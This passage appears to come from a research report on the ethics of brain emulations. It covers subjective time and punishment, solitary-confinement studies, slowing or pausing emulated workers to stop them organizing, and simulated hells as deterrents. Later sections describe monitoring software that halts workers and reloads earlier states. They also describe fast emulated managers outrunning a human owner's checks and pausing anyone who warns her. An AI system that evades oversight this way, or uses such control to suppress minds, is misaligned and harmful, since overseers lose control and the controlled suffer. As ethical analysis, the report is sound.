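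This defeats the argument from indistinguishability, but it does not show that clock time is the right measure. If both minds run at the same speed, the mind in pain for two seconds goes through twice as much brain activity, so its pain also lasts twice as long in subjective time. A case that separates clock time from subjective time would need the two-second pain to consist of the same brain activity run at half speed, and then it is much less obvious that the two-second pain is worse.

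### The argument from computational equivalence

The other argument is that every run of Simone's life is the same computation. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, specifies a sequence of steps but not how long each step takes. According to this argument, if a mind is a computation of this kind, its running time cannot affect what the mind is like or how well its life goes.

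Mogensen thinks this mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about minds. Critics of the computational theory of mind, such as van Gelder and Port, have long objected that thinking happens in real time and that a Turing machine leaves this out. Defenders usually reply that we can add information about how long the brain takes over each operation, not that timing is irrelevant. Conscious experience also happens in time, so a model that leaves time out is probably incomplete, and the omission doesn't show that time doesn't matter.

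Some philosophers go further and make timing part of the computation itself. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) cites an argument by O'Ritchie and Klein that in real-time computing, doing the task includes getting the timing right. It treats this as enriching the computational view of mind, not rejecting it. If an emulation's timing has to match its surroundings, a fast mind in an equally fast virtual cell would meet the requirement. If each step has to take as long as it does in a living brain, running the emulation 52,560 times faster would be a different computation, and it might produce different pain or none.

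### Two brains at different speeds

The case for equal suffering can be made by imagining two living brains that go through the same physical events in the same order. In one of them, signals travel twice as fast and the neurons wait half as long between firings. Both people undergo the same ordeal, which takes an hour for one and half an hour for the other. They have the same thoughts, beg for mercy the same number of times, and remember the same things afterwards, so they seem to have suffered equally.

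Mogensen could extend his rebuttal to this case by saying that describing the brains as the same series of events again leaves out time, and that leaving it out can't prove it is unimportant. That is correct, but the example also relies on our direct judgment about the two people. Anyone who thinks the slower person suffered twice as much has to say what the extra harm was. It made no difference to anything that person thought, said or remembered, so the only available answer is that the pain lasted longer.

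For some, that answer will be enough. But it has consequences that are hard to accept:

- An operator could make any punishment less bad by buying faster hardware. At factor 1,000,000, a thousand years of torture would be about as bad as a working day of it, although the victim would experience every year.
- An operator could make a pain worse by slowing the victim down. At one ten-billionth of human speed, a single subjective second of pain would last 317 years. By the clock, a stubbed toe would be a worse punishment than most of those in this report.

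The problem extends beyond pain. *The Value of Time*, a 2015 blog post, notes that theories of welfare usually count how long a person is happy or has her desires satisfied. If that time is measured by the clock, living the same life at double speed would halve its value, which the post calls a "perhaps awkward result".

The clock-time view faces a further difficulty because a processor can sit idle between computations. To run a mind at human speed, it could spend a whole millisecond computing each millisecond of brain activity, or it could do the computation in a nanosecond and stand idle until the next millisecond begins. If the mind feels no pain while the processor is idle, a year of pain run in the second way contains only about 32 seconds of pain by the clock, even though it ends a year after it started. How bad the punishment was would then depend on how the processor scheduled its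 work. If the pain instead continues during the idle time, perhaps because the machine still holds the painful state in memory, an operator who paused a mind in pain and forgot about it would be torturing it for as long as the machine stayed on.

Measuring suffering in subjective time also has awkward consequences. A rescuer would have to help one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed before helping up to a thousand humans in equal pain. Fast minds would also have enormous claims on resources, as Shulman and Bostrom recognize. Many people would object to giving fast minds such priority, but these consequences seem easier to accept than the idea that running the same suffering on a faster processor makes it less bad.

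It is also unclear what unit should measure an amount of thinking. Mogensen doubts that we can compare such amounts across very different minds, and likens it to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This objection is serious when comparing a human with a fly, but much weaker for two runs of the same emulation, where every state in one run has a counterpart in the other. The unit has to be simulated brain activity, not processor steps. Otherwise, an operator could double a prisoner's suffering by computing the same second of brain activity in twice as many steps.

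Speed may matter less on theories of welfare that give less weight to feelings. If welfare depends on whether people get what they want, a prisoner who wants her children to be safe has that wish fulfilled or frustrated at any speed factor. But some defenders of these theories think that how long a person has a desire, or has it satisfied, also matters, and they would still need to decide whether to measure that time as the prisoner experiences it or as it passes in the outside world.

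On balance, it is more plausible that two runs of the same brain through the same states are equally bad, whatever their speed. This is compatible with Mogensen's suggestion, in a working paper, that neither felt duration nor clock time may matter fundamentally. A longer pain might normally be worse because of some deeper property that every run of the same computation could share. Mogensen does not pursue this option in the published version, but grants, for the sake of argument, that felt duration is a plausible explanation if Simone's lives are equally good.

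The question is still open, but that offers little reassurance to an operator who wants to avoid doing serious harm. Someone who sees only a one-in-ten chance that subjective time is the right measure should still, on expected value, treat a year of pain run in ten minutes as equivalent to about five weeks of pain.

### Three cases

The table applies both measures to pains of equal intensity.

| Case | Length in subjective time | Length in clock time |
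|---|---|---|
| A year of pain run in ten minutes | 1 year | 10 minutes |
| The same year at normal speed | 1 year | 1 year |
| Two seconds of pain at normal speed, with a century's pause between them | 2 seconds | 2 seconds, or a century if a paused mind still hurts |

The views disagree most about the year run in ten minutes. Even if clock time is the right measure of the pain, this case differs from ten minutes of pain for an ordinary person, because the emulation comes out with a year of memories and whatever damage a year of pain does to a mind. Those harms last into the rest of its life. Mogensen's argument does not apply to them, because he compares pains that are alike in every other respect.

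At normal speed, a year of pain lasts a year both by the clock and in the prisoner's experience, but the prisoner also loses a year of the outside world. Friends move away, children grow up, and skills go out of date. A prisoner who serves the year in ten minutes avoids these losses, which could matter to a court deciding how to measure a sentence.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* quotes a version of the pause puzzle from the philosopher Derek Shiller: if we stop a computation midway through an experience for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch, or does the subject feel nothing? The emulation would notice no gap, and the natural view is that it feels nothing during the pause, since nothing is happening in its brain. Mogensen can agree, because a clock-time view only has to count the time that pain fills. He does mention that consciousness might hold each frame until the next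 one replaces it, as a liquid crystal screen holds an image. But a living brain stays active between frames and a paused emulation does not, so this gives little reason to think that a frozen mind suffers for a century.

An operator who only wants to frighten someone does not need to settle whether a year run in minutes is a year for the sufferer. The target has to imagine a year of pain, one day after another, and will probably find it frightening even if only ten minutes would pass outside the simulation. The threat would fail only against a target who sincerely believed that pain run at high speed hardly counts, and who could keep believing it when the pain was about to start.

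## What long isolation and pain do to a human mind

An emulation that lives through a year of punishment keeps the memories and the damage, even if only ten minutes have passed outside. If the emulation is accurate, the damage should resemble what the same year would do to a living person, so studies of people are the best guide available. Most of these studies concern prisoners in solitary confinement. Researchers know much less about prolonged severe pain, because they could not ethically inflict it for years. Torture survivors often have lasting post-traumatic symptoms, but many also lived through war, prison or exile, so it is hard to tell how much the pain alone contributed.

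### What studies of solitary confinement have found

Prisons that use solitary confinement usually keep people alone in a cell for 22 to 24 hours a day. *Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies that compared isolated prisoners with others in the same kind of prison. Five of the studies, with 4,517 prisoners, had symptom scores that the reviewers could combine. On average, isolated prisoners scored 0.45 standard deviations worse. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner had worse symptoms than about two-thirds of the others. The difference was similar for depression and anxiety (0.41), hostility (0.38) and psychotic symptoms (0.35).

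This is a moderate effect, and Luigi and colleagues note that isolation rarely leads to a full psychotic disorder. But the average may understate the harm, because prisons often move people who break down to other units, where a study of isolated prisoners would miss them. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an interview study of 55 prisoners who had no mental disorder before their isolation. Prisons had transferred 40 percent of them to a psychiatric unit because they deteriorated or threatened or attempted suicide. The interview study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have deteriorated in an ordinary cell.

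Few studies have tested the same prisoners repeatedly, and their results conflict. In Canada, Zinger and Wichmann found that isolated prisoners improved over two months. In Denmark, Andersen and colleagues followed prisoners for up to three months and found that those in isolation stayed depressed and anxious while the others got better. Isolation may therefore harm prisoners partly by preventing the recovery that most people make after the shock of arriving in prison.

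Death records provide evidence that does not depend on what prisoners choose to report. *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 229,274 people who left North Carolina prisons between 2000 and 2015. After adjustment for age, criminal record, mental health treatment and other differences, people who had spent any time in isolation were 24 percent more likely to die in their first year out, 78 percent more likely to die by suicide and 54 percent more likely to die by homicide. Suicide was still rare, with an unadjusted yearly rate of about 48 per 100,000 among those who had been isolated and 36 per 100,000 among the rest.

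The risk of death after release was 17 percent higher for people who had been isolated for up to 14 days in a row, the limit in United Nations rules, and 34 percent higher for those isolated longer. For suicide, the increases were 72 and 81 percent, so most of the extra risk was already present after short stays. Homicides and overdoses are barely relevant to an emulation on a server, but the suicides may reflect lasting psychological harm.

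### The Colorado study

*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known contrary evidence. The researchers expected men in isolation to deteriorate, and those with mental illness to deteriorate fastest. They recruited 270 men in Colorado prisons and gave them written tests of anxiety, depression, psychosis and other symptoms about every three months for a year. Some of the men had been sent to a high-security prison, where they spent around 23 hours a day alone. Others had faced the same kind of disciplinary hearing but returned to ordinary prisons, and others lived in a psychiatric prison.

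Every group improved, mostly between the first and second tests, and then stayed about the same. Over the year, 20 percent of the men improved and 7 percent got worse. The isolated men had many symptoms, but they had them from the start, and so did most of the comparison groups.

Stuart Grassian, a psychiatrist who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over solitary confinement, criticized these results in *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study* (2010). He argued that prisoners have good reasons to hide weakness, and that nobody had shown the written tests to be accurate for people in their position. He also cited the prison's records, which listed 37 psychiatric emergencies among the 59 mentally ill men in isolation and three among the 33 mentally ill men in ordinary prisons.

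Maureen O'Keefe, the lead researcher, replied in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). She wrote that her team had counted emergencies too broadly, and that one man with many of them had a long history of harming himself before the study began. She also argued that about twice as many men had emergencies in the psychiatric prison as among the mentally ill men in isolation, so by Grassian's reasoning the psychiatric prison might look twice as harmful. That comparison is weak because the psychiatric prison took the most disturbed men. Her point about the man with many emergencies is stronger, since a few people can account for most of 37 emergencies.

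A more basic problem is that the two groups' experiences overlapped. Men in both groups waited for their hearings in punishment cells, and some later moved between isolation and ordinary prison. The isolated men had spent an average of 30 days in segregation before their first test, so the study could have missed harm done in the first month. Solitary Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against solitary confinement, quotes the psychologist Craig Haney's judgment that the "comparison groups were not comparable". Haney writes in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018) that findings of harm have been strikingly consistent since the early nineteenth century.

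One longtime critic of high-security isolation did not reject the study and was less dismayed by its results than other critics were. Human Rights Watch (2011), which had a representative on the study's advisory board, published the critic's article. O'Keefe warns against applying the results to harsher prisons, since the Colorado men could earn televisions and extra family visits. In her report, she also warns against applying them beyond one year. The study is reasonable evidence that a year alone in a cell with some comforts does not usually severely damage a person's mind, but poor evidence about the effects of a year in an empty room.

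### Who ends up in isolation

Prisoners with mental illness are more likely to be isolated, so they would be overrepresented in isolation even if it did no harm. Giguère and colleagues combined five studies with 27,455 prisoners and found that those with a mental disorder had 23 percent higher odds of disciplinary isolation, and those with a personality disorder had 66 percent higher odds. *Primary Psychoses Among Sentenced Prisoners in Finland* (2026) found that prisoners who had ever had a psychotic illness were also more likely to report having been in solitary.

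This makes even large differences hard to interpret. In a study of 134,188 people in New York City jails, also summarized by Giguère and colleagues, disciplinary isolation was associated with about ten times the odds of self-harm. Isolation may have driven people to hurt themselves, but people already in distress may also have broken more rules and been isolated for it. Some may have hurt themselves to get out of isolation.

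Assigning prisoners to isolation at random would solve the problem but would be unethical. The randomized trial in *Reforming solitary confinement* tested a program that helps people leave isolation, not isolation itself. Following new prisoners from the day they arrive is difficult too. Stephenson, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment*, tried this with 149 men at a London prison. Within three months they had lost 44 percent of the men to transfers and releases, and only two of the 82 they analyzed had been in solitary.

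The pandemic came closer to an experiment. From March 2020, prisons in England and Wales stopped visits, classes and most work for nearly everyone, so isolation did not depend on how prisoners behaved. Gutridge, Pierce and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods investigation into the prevalence, patterns and determinants of prisoner self-harm*, compared self-harm before and during these restrictions, allowing for existing trends. Self-harm fell by 8 percent in men's prisons and rose by 7 percent in women's. Self-harm that needed hospital treatment fell by 21 percent among men and rose by 43 percent among women.

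Many prisoners shared cells during the restrictions, so the conditions were not the same as solitary confinement. Prisons also installed telephones in cells and gave out phone credit, and both measures were associated with less self-harm among men. Some people felt safer with everyone locked up. The harm of isolation probably depends on what it takes away, such as contact with friends or exposure to bullies.

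Prior illness is unlikely to fully explain why isolated prisoners fare worse than others. When Luigi and colleagues left out a study of only mentally ill prisoners, the difference between the two groups grew from 0.45 to 0.51 standard deviations. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues still found more deaths among people who had been isolated after adjusting for mental health treatment, but they didn't know people's diagnoses or why they had been isolated. Solitary confinement probably causes harm, but we don't know how much of the measured difference it accounts for.

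An operator could test whether isolation itself harms an emulated mind by running two copies from the same saved moment, one alone and one in company. The copies would have identical histories up to that point, so selection could not explain any later difference between them. The experiment would be cruel, but it would be better controlled than any study of solitary confinement done so far.

### Isolation without walls

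An emulated mind that runs much faster than its friends is isolated even if it isn't confined. At 1,000 times their speed, a conversation in which a friend took a minute over each of ten replies would last nearly a week for the emulation. If the friend slept for eight hours, the emulation would wait eleven months for the next message. A human voice slowed a thousandfold is too low to hear, so the operator's software would have to record each sentence and replay it at the emulation's speed. If the emulation ran faster still, so that a subjective year passed in ten minutes, a friend who took a minute over each reply could answer only ten times that year.

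Luke Davies raised a similar concern about Roache's proposals in *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a 2014 post on the Practical Ethics blog. He wrote that if a drug made time seem to pass more slowly by speeding up the prisoner's mental processes, the outside world could not keep up, and the prisoner would be confined to their own thoughts for as long as the drug lasted. He considered this a form of psychological torture.

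The objection also applies to a fast emulation that depends on the outside world for company. It is weaker if the operator speeds up the surroundings and runs other minds at the same speed. Davies thought a thousand years of virtual hard labor would still do severe psychological damage, but he offered no evidence. He later agreed in the comments that people's responses to very long sentences would have to be studied empirically.

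An emulation alone in an empty virtual room might have even less stimulation than a prisoner in solitary, who still hears doors, receives meals and sees guards. Experiments on sensory deprivation may therefore be a better guide. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal paid male students to lie on a bed day and night wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many saw things that weren't there. O'Keefe rightly objects, in the National Institute of Justice article, that such conditions bear little resemblance to a modern prison, but an operator could easily create an environment as bare as the laboratory. The students could leave whenever they liked, however, and a few days can't show what would happen to someone who had to stay for years.

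Crews in long confinement experiments have done much better. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for the Mars-500 experiment. Their messages to mission control took minutes to arrive, as they would on a real flight to Mars, and all six stayed to the end. They were screened volunteers with work, one another's company and a known release date, and a prisoner might have none of these advantages. But the experiment suggests that people can tolerate slow contact with the outside world if they have company where they are. Hanson expects ems to be copied in whole teams, and many of them to socialize mainly with their own team, so even very fast workers would have someone to talk to.

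### From years to centuries

No human evidence covers isolation lasting anywhere near a thousand years. Brinkley-Rubinstein and colleagues cite a survey in which 25 American prison systems were holding more than 3,500 people who had been in isolation for over three years, two-thirds of them for over six. The studies are also shorter than the longest sentences, and Luigi and colleagues could not work out how harm grows with time because too few studies recorded how long each prisoner had been isolated.

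Short-term trends in the harm from isolation give absurd results when extended far enough. In a Louisiana survey that Giguère and colleagues describe, each 90-day stay in disciplinary isolation raised the odds of later self-harm by about 3 percent. If that increase compounded, ten years of such stays would multiply the odds by about 3.3, and a thousand years would multiply them by about 10⁵². Long before then, either the prisoner would be almost certain to self-harm or the trend would have changed, and we cannot learn which from a survey of people who spent months in isolation.

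People might instead get used to their punishment. Luigi and colleagues cite some studies suggesting that the effects of isolation fade with time, although in at least one of these, longer stays went with more hostility. Sandberg, commenting on Davies's post at Practical Ethics, expected people to adapt better than we tend to think. He called hopelessness "a killer" but added that "people are good at finding hope even in minor things". If he is right, the hundredth year in a virtual cell could be much less bad than the first. Severe pain may be harder to adapt to than boredom, particularly if the operator keeps changing it.

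A mind might also break down. In a human prison, a breakdown often ends the isolation because staff move the prisoner to a hospital or the prisoner dies. An emulation cannot die of neglect, and it cannot escape by suicide unless the operator allows it to end its own run. It could therefore continue in a state that no human has survived long enough for anyone to study. It might suffer more, or it might become too confused to suffer much.

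An operator who wanted to keep the suffering from fading could reload an earlier saved state whenever the prisoner adapted or broke down. But the prisoner would lose all memory of the time since that state. If the operator reloaded the same state every week, a thousand-year sentence would become about 52,000 first weeks, and the prisoner would never remember more than one of them.

To make a prisoner live through the full thousand years without adapting, the operator would have to change how the mind responds to experience. Hanson assumes that when ems first arrive, people will still understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks. If so, an operator might well be unable to prevent both habituation and breakdown while leaving the rest of the person intact. Anyone who later learned how could make very long punishments much worse.

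Even a comfortable mind may not stay flexible for centuries. Hanson expects emulated minds to become less adaptable as they gain experience, and to retire within a few subjective centuries because they can no longer compete with younger ones. He reasons from other complex systems that become rigid as they adapt to a particular environment, since nobody has lived long enough to test this in humans. A mind that spent three centuries adapting to an empty room might be unable to cope with anything else.

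### What an operator would get back

An operator who wanted a usable worker would care what condition a prisoner was in after a thousand years, even if a cruel court might not. The prison studies suggest that most people could still function after weeks or months alone, though on average with more depression, anxiety and hostility. Hostility might be the most damaging of these for an operator, because an angry worker could sabotage the work or wait for a chance to retaliate. Luigi and colleagues cite several studies in which solitary confinement did not reduce prisoners' misconduct, and some in which misconduct may have increased.

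An operator could avoid the damage by deleting the punished worker and restoring a copy saved before the punishment. The restored worker would be as capable as before, but it would not remember the punishment and so would have learned nothing from it. The operator could show it a recording, but that would work as a threat, much as it would for any other worker who saw it. For the worker to fear the punishment from experience, the operator would have to keep the memory, and probably some of the harm that came with it.

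The operator could punish several copies in different ways and keep whichever came out frightened but still able to work. That would take more computing and make more minds suffer. Choosing copies this way could also select for those that were good at hiding their anger, much as Grassian thought prisoners hid their symptoms from the Colorado researchers. An operator who mainly wanted good work would do better to keep any punishment short and give fast workers company at their own speed.

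## Slowing or pausing minds to deny them time to organize

Workers running at the same speed can also talk to each other about their operator. They might compare grievances, work out whom to trust, agree on a plan and carry it out, perhaps by stopping work or appealing to somebody outside. All of this takes subjective time, and the operator decides how much of it they get before its managers respond.

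### Relative speed

The managers' advantage is their speed factor divided by the workers' speed factor. The last row of the table reverses the usual positions, because the workers run faster than their human owner.

| Workers' speed factor | Speed factor of those in charge | Workers' time in one clock day | Time for those in charge | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 2.7 years | 1,000 |
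| 1/1,000 | 1 | 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 2.7 years | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.7 years | 24 hours | 1/1,000 |

At 1/1,000 of human speed, an emulated worker experiences about 86 seconds per day, just about enough time to ask a colleague whether she is unhappy and hear her answer. A manager running at 1,000 times human speed then has almost three years of subjective time to prepare a response before the next day is over.

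Suppose the workers need a subjective time T to organize, and the managers need a subjective time D to notice and stop them. If r is the relative speed, the workers finish first only if

T < D ÷ r

If the managers need a 40-hour week and run 1,000 times faster than the workers, the workers experience less than two and a half minutes in that time. If the managers run 1,000,000 times faster, the workers experience 0.14 seconds, less than a person needs to react to a flash of light.

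Slowing the workers has the same effect on r as speeding up the managers, but it also leaves the workers less subjective time to talk with outside allies. If a human inspector visits for an hour, a worker running at factor 1 has the whole hour to talk, while a worker at 1/1,000 experiences only 3.6 seconds.

Workers could reduce T by planning before the operator slows them. Copies of the same original have a further advantage, because Hanson expects them to trust each other more than we trust our families and to negotiate over labor as "clans." If a thousand copies all remember deciding to stop work if their speed is ever cut, they could do so without conferring. But he also expects ems to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, and to be especially loyal in unusual situations because they suspect a simulation. A worker might therefore mistake a colleague's proposal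 to strike for a test and report it.

### What the target would notice

If the operator slows a whole workforce together with its virtual surroundings, the workers can detect the slowdown only through information from the outside world. At 1/1,000 of normal speed, a customer who took a day to answer a question would seem to answer in 86 seconds, and almost three years of news would arrive each subjective day. The operator could falsify dates and hold back messages, but this would be hard to sustain if the work involved much contact with outsiders.

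Slowing only the suspected organizers keeps everyone else productive, but it is hard to hide. An organizer who ran at a tenth of her colleagues' speed would hear them talk ten times too fast, and she would seem to them almost to have stopped. Even a 1 percent slowdown would put her 14 minutes behind them by the end of the day. The operator could instead slow her only while she was off duty, but at a thousandth of normal speed, an eight-hour evening would last 29 seconds for her, and she would surely notice the lost time. Her colleagues would also learn whom the operator suspected, which might frighten them or give them a cause to organize around.

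A paused organizer notices nothing until she resumes and sees that the clocks have jumped ahead. If the operator pauses everyone at once, along with their surroundings, nobody inside can tell. Pausing everyone is probably the most powerful method, because it makes fast managers unnecessary. Monitoring software could halt the workforce whenever somebody mentioned a strike, and a human operator could spend a week reading the transcript before resuming them. The operator could also restore everyone from the last archive copy, which on Hanson's estimate could be at most five subjective minutes old. The workers would forget the conversation, but would probably have it again unless the operator separated them.

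An operator could also keep workers apart by running them at speeds too different for conversation. Workers at speed factors of 1 and 1,000 would notice the mismatch, since one would see the other move too fast to follow and the other would see almost no movement, but they might not recognize it as a means of control. Hanson expects speeds to clump at levels about eight times apart, and cities to separate into regions for different speeds, without anyone intending to divide the workers. Mismatched workers could still write to each other, since each could read at their own speed. The operator would therefore have to censor their messages too, and if that worked, the mismatch would add little to their isolation.

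### Speed and rank

In Hanson's forecast, the typical em works at about 1,000 times human speed, and managers and programmers run fast so that one mind can coordinate more tasks. Faster ems have higher status, and because ems cluster around certain speeds, each common speed becomes a distinct social level. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than among humans, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else.

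Retired ems can live very cheaply by running slowly. By default, other ems do not see retirees in shared virtual spaces, although they can ask to. A slow retiree also depends on em civilization surviving for a long time by the clock. Hanson very roughly estimates that the whole em era might last a year or two, in which case a retiree running at 1/1,000 of human speed would experience less than 18 subjective hours of it.

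He thinks that "one em one vote" would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. With equal votes, anyone could win an election by making enough copies. With speed-weighted votes, copying would bring no advantage if running costs are proportional to speed, because one em at factor 1,000 would cost as much to run as a thousand ems at factor 1 and have as many votes. But a million workers at 1/1,000 would have only as many votes as one manager at factor 1,000. An operator could take away nearly all the workers' influence by slowing them before an election.

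Hanson says speed-weighted voting would also require intrusive monitoring, presumably to check how fast everyone was running. If the workers or an independent court could read the monitoring records, they could catch an operator who had secretly slowed people down.

### A right to live in real time

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg raised the question of "time-rate rights" in a talk in New York, asking whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact properly with the rest of society. The article's writer supported the idea and wanted to add it to a list of rights for emulations he had proposed in 2010, which already included a right not to be shut down against one's will. That right might forbid a pause, but an operator could comply with it while running an emulation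 at a billionth of human speed.

A right to human speed would protect an emulation that mostly deals with humans, but would do much less for a worker at factor 1 whose managers and colleagues run at 1,000. The law could instead let emulations run as fast as those who have power over them, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware. Running one worker at factor 1,000 for a clock year would cost $17.5 million at 2026 prices, based on the lowest estimate of what a brain needs.

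It would be far cheaper to give workers a right to match the other side's speed only while negotiating, voting or appealing against a decision. On the same estimate, a subjective hour of negotiation would cost about $2 per worker, whether they ran at factor 1 or 1,000. The workers would also need time to consult each other beforehand, but two subjective weeks would cost less than $700 each.

### What is wrong with a pause that nobody feels

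A paused mind most likely has no experiences, so the pause itself does not hurt. But pausing a mind to stop it from organizing may still be wrong. Few people would excuse somebody who drugged a colleague so that she slept through a strike vote, even if the sleep did not hurt her.

The paused worker loses opportunities. If somebody restarts her after 50 years, she has used up none of her own life, but she has missed her children growing up. She also risks never waking. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the company fails or loses her file, she has about an 8 percent chance of surviving a 50-year pause. At the same yearly risk, a mind slowed to 1/1,000 of normal speed could expect to last another 20 years by the clock but would experience only about a week of subjective time, so slowing someone that much would be close to killing them.

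A paused em's skills also go out of date. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold during a one-year pause, and she might return with nothing left to bargain with. Elections and lawsuits continue without her, and the law on pausing could change while everyone with a reason to object was paused.

Domination explains what is wrong with a ten-minute pause that stops somebody from speaking at a meeting better than any of these losses does. Political philosophers understand domination as a power to interfere in someone's life at will, whether or not anybody uses it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) discusses the closely related problem of vulnerability. Following the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, he treats one person as vulnerable to another if the other is her only source of something she needs to flourish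 and is free to withhold it. Running time qualifies, since an emulation needs it to have any life at all. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so an emulation would be less vulnerable if several independent companies could host it or if the law limited an operator's discretion.

Chomanski does not think vulnerability alone makes it wrong to create emulations. In his thought experiment, a genie offers a man named Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a human life. The child will have an implant that lets Balthasar alter its moods and intelligence, or kill it, by pressing a button. Chomanski argues that it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world can be relied on to act justly, but not if they are selfish and cruel. Real people fall between these extremes, so for them the answer depends on institutions that prevent abuse. He thinks competing institutions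 would probably do this better than a central monopoly.

Someone who objects to domination would reply that even if Balthasar is just, his child lives only by his permission. Both sides can condemn an operator who pauses people to silence them, so their disagreement matters less in that case. Competition between hosts also can't protect emulations by itself, because a paused emulation can't ask to leave. Someone outside, such as a trustee, would need the authority to restart it or move it elsewhere.

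### What the operator gives up

Slowed workers produce less. At 1/1,000 speed, a one-hour task takes six weeks. The computing cost stays about the same, at least until the worker is so slow that memory becomes the main cost, as Grace explains. But the operator loses time, and in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a faster competitor would take the customer long before the task was finished. Slowing is therefore most useful against minds whose work the operator does not need, such as prisoners, retirees, or off-duty workers.

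However, slowing workers in their free time would be inefficient. Hanson expects leisure usually to run faster than work, which suits an employer because a fast break takes less time away from the job. If workers spend 12 subjective hours off duty at eight times their working speed, their colleagues are without them for only an hour and a half. The workers would have 12 hours to plot, while a supervisor at working speed would have an hour and a half to catch them.

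An employer could deny workers time more cheaply by making them short-lived. Hanson expects temporary copies called "spurs" to do most of the work. Spurs would last no longer than a working day before ending or retiring, and many of their tasks would take only a subjective hour. A spur would have little time to organize and could not carry a grievance over to the next task, though it could follow a plan its original made before the copying.

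### When workers run faster than their owner

A human owner cannot keep up with emulated workers who run much faster. In a 2016 blog post, Caplan argued that humans would control the first emulations, choose docile people to copy, and keep most of the copies as slaves. He thought employers would know exactly what a worker could do after testing a few dozen copies. Peter McCluskey disagreed in the comments. He wrote that an owner who checked on performance once a day would see an ordinary worker only once every three or four of the worker's years (2.7 years at a speedup of 1,000). Top managers would do millennia of work between checks. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, and thought it was nothing like the conditions in which slavery had worked well. McCluskey expected a company under close human control to be too static to compete, and he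 saw nothing to stop emulations from starting their own companies and getting rich before humans could react.

The difference in speed strongly supports him. At 1,000 times human speed, workers who need 100 hours to organize finish in six minutes of the owner's time. The owner could pause them for inspection, but she would lose most of their output. If she spent an hour reviewing each subjective day, the workers would run for 86 seconds, then stand idle for an hour. Their average speed would fall from 1,000 to about 23 times human speed, and a rival who let the same workers run freely would get about 43 times as much done.

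The argument is weaker if the owner delegates the monitoring. Monitoring software can run as fast as the workers, and emulated managers can run faster, so Caplan's slave owners might keep control without watching the workers themselves. But the software would have to recognize plots that nobody had foreseen, and the managers would have interests of their own. McCluskey expects them to feel empathy for their emulated employees, as human managers do for human employees, and is less sure they would feel it for humans.

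If these managers also set the speeds, they have the advantage regardless of who legally owns the company. At factor 1,000, they would have 17 subjective hours to react while the owner typed a one-minute order, and they could pause any worker who tried to warn her. A switch that cuts the power to every machine would give her some control over the clock, but she would have to learn of the plot within those six minutes to use it in time.

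## Simulated hells and the theory of deterrence

An operator who slows or pauses workers must detect a plot before it succeeds. A sufficiently frightening threat might make detection unnecessary by deterring everyone from plotting. The most extreme threat is a simulated hell, a virtual environment built to make its inhabitants suffer for a very long subjective time, as retribution or as a warning.

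A simulated hell is appealing as a deterrent because the operator might never have to use it. To the extent that ordinary prisons deter crime, they do so by holding large numbers of real people for years. If the threat of a thousand years of pain stopped every potential murderer, there would be no victims and no one to punish. Even someone who cares a great deal about suffering might then prefer the simulated hell to a prison. But the threat works only if a very severe punishment can make up for a small chance of receiving it.

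### Trading certainty for severity

The standard model of this trade comes from the Chicago economist Gary Becker (1974), whose essay *Crime and Punishment* first appeared in 1968. He assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. If the offense is worth Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing f, then the expected utility of the offense is

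p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values an outcome. For someone who is neutral about risk, only the product p × f matters. A 1-in-2 chance of two years in prison then deters exactly as well as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand years, because both come to one expected year.

Because catching people is expensive, punishing a few with thousand-year sentences appears to save money. Suppose thieves commit 10,000 thefts. If each theft carries a 1-in-2 chance of a two-year sentence, the police and courts have to convict 5,000 thieves, who serve 10,000 years in total. If each theft carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand-year sentence, they have to convict only ten, who also serve 10,000 years in total. The prisoners' computing costs are the same, but nearly all the police work disappears. Becker's figures for the United States in 1965 suggest how much this could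 save. Police, prosecutors and courts cost about $3.2 billion that year, while corrections cost about $1 billion.

Becker measures the total loss from crime as

L = D + C + b × p × f × O

where O is the number of offenses, D is the net harm they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The coefficient b is what a punishment costs everyone, including the offender, for each unit it costs the offender. For a fine it is about zero, because somebody else receives the money. For prison it is well above 1, because society also pays for guards and buildings. Becker puts torture close to 1, presumably because it costs other people little.

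When b falls, the model favors harsher punishments and fewer convictions. A simulated hell on cheap hardware would have a b close to 1, and an operator who gave no weight to the prisoner's suffering would treat b as almost zero. Emulation also removes the limit that a human lifespan puts on f. If punishment is nearly free, Becker's assumptions therefore favor extreme sentences for the few offenders unlucky enough to be convicted.

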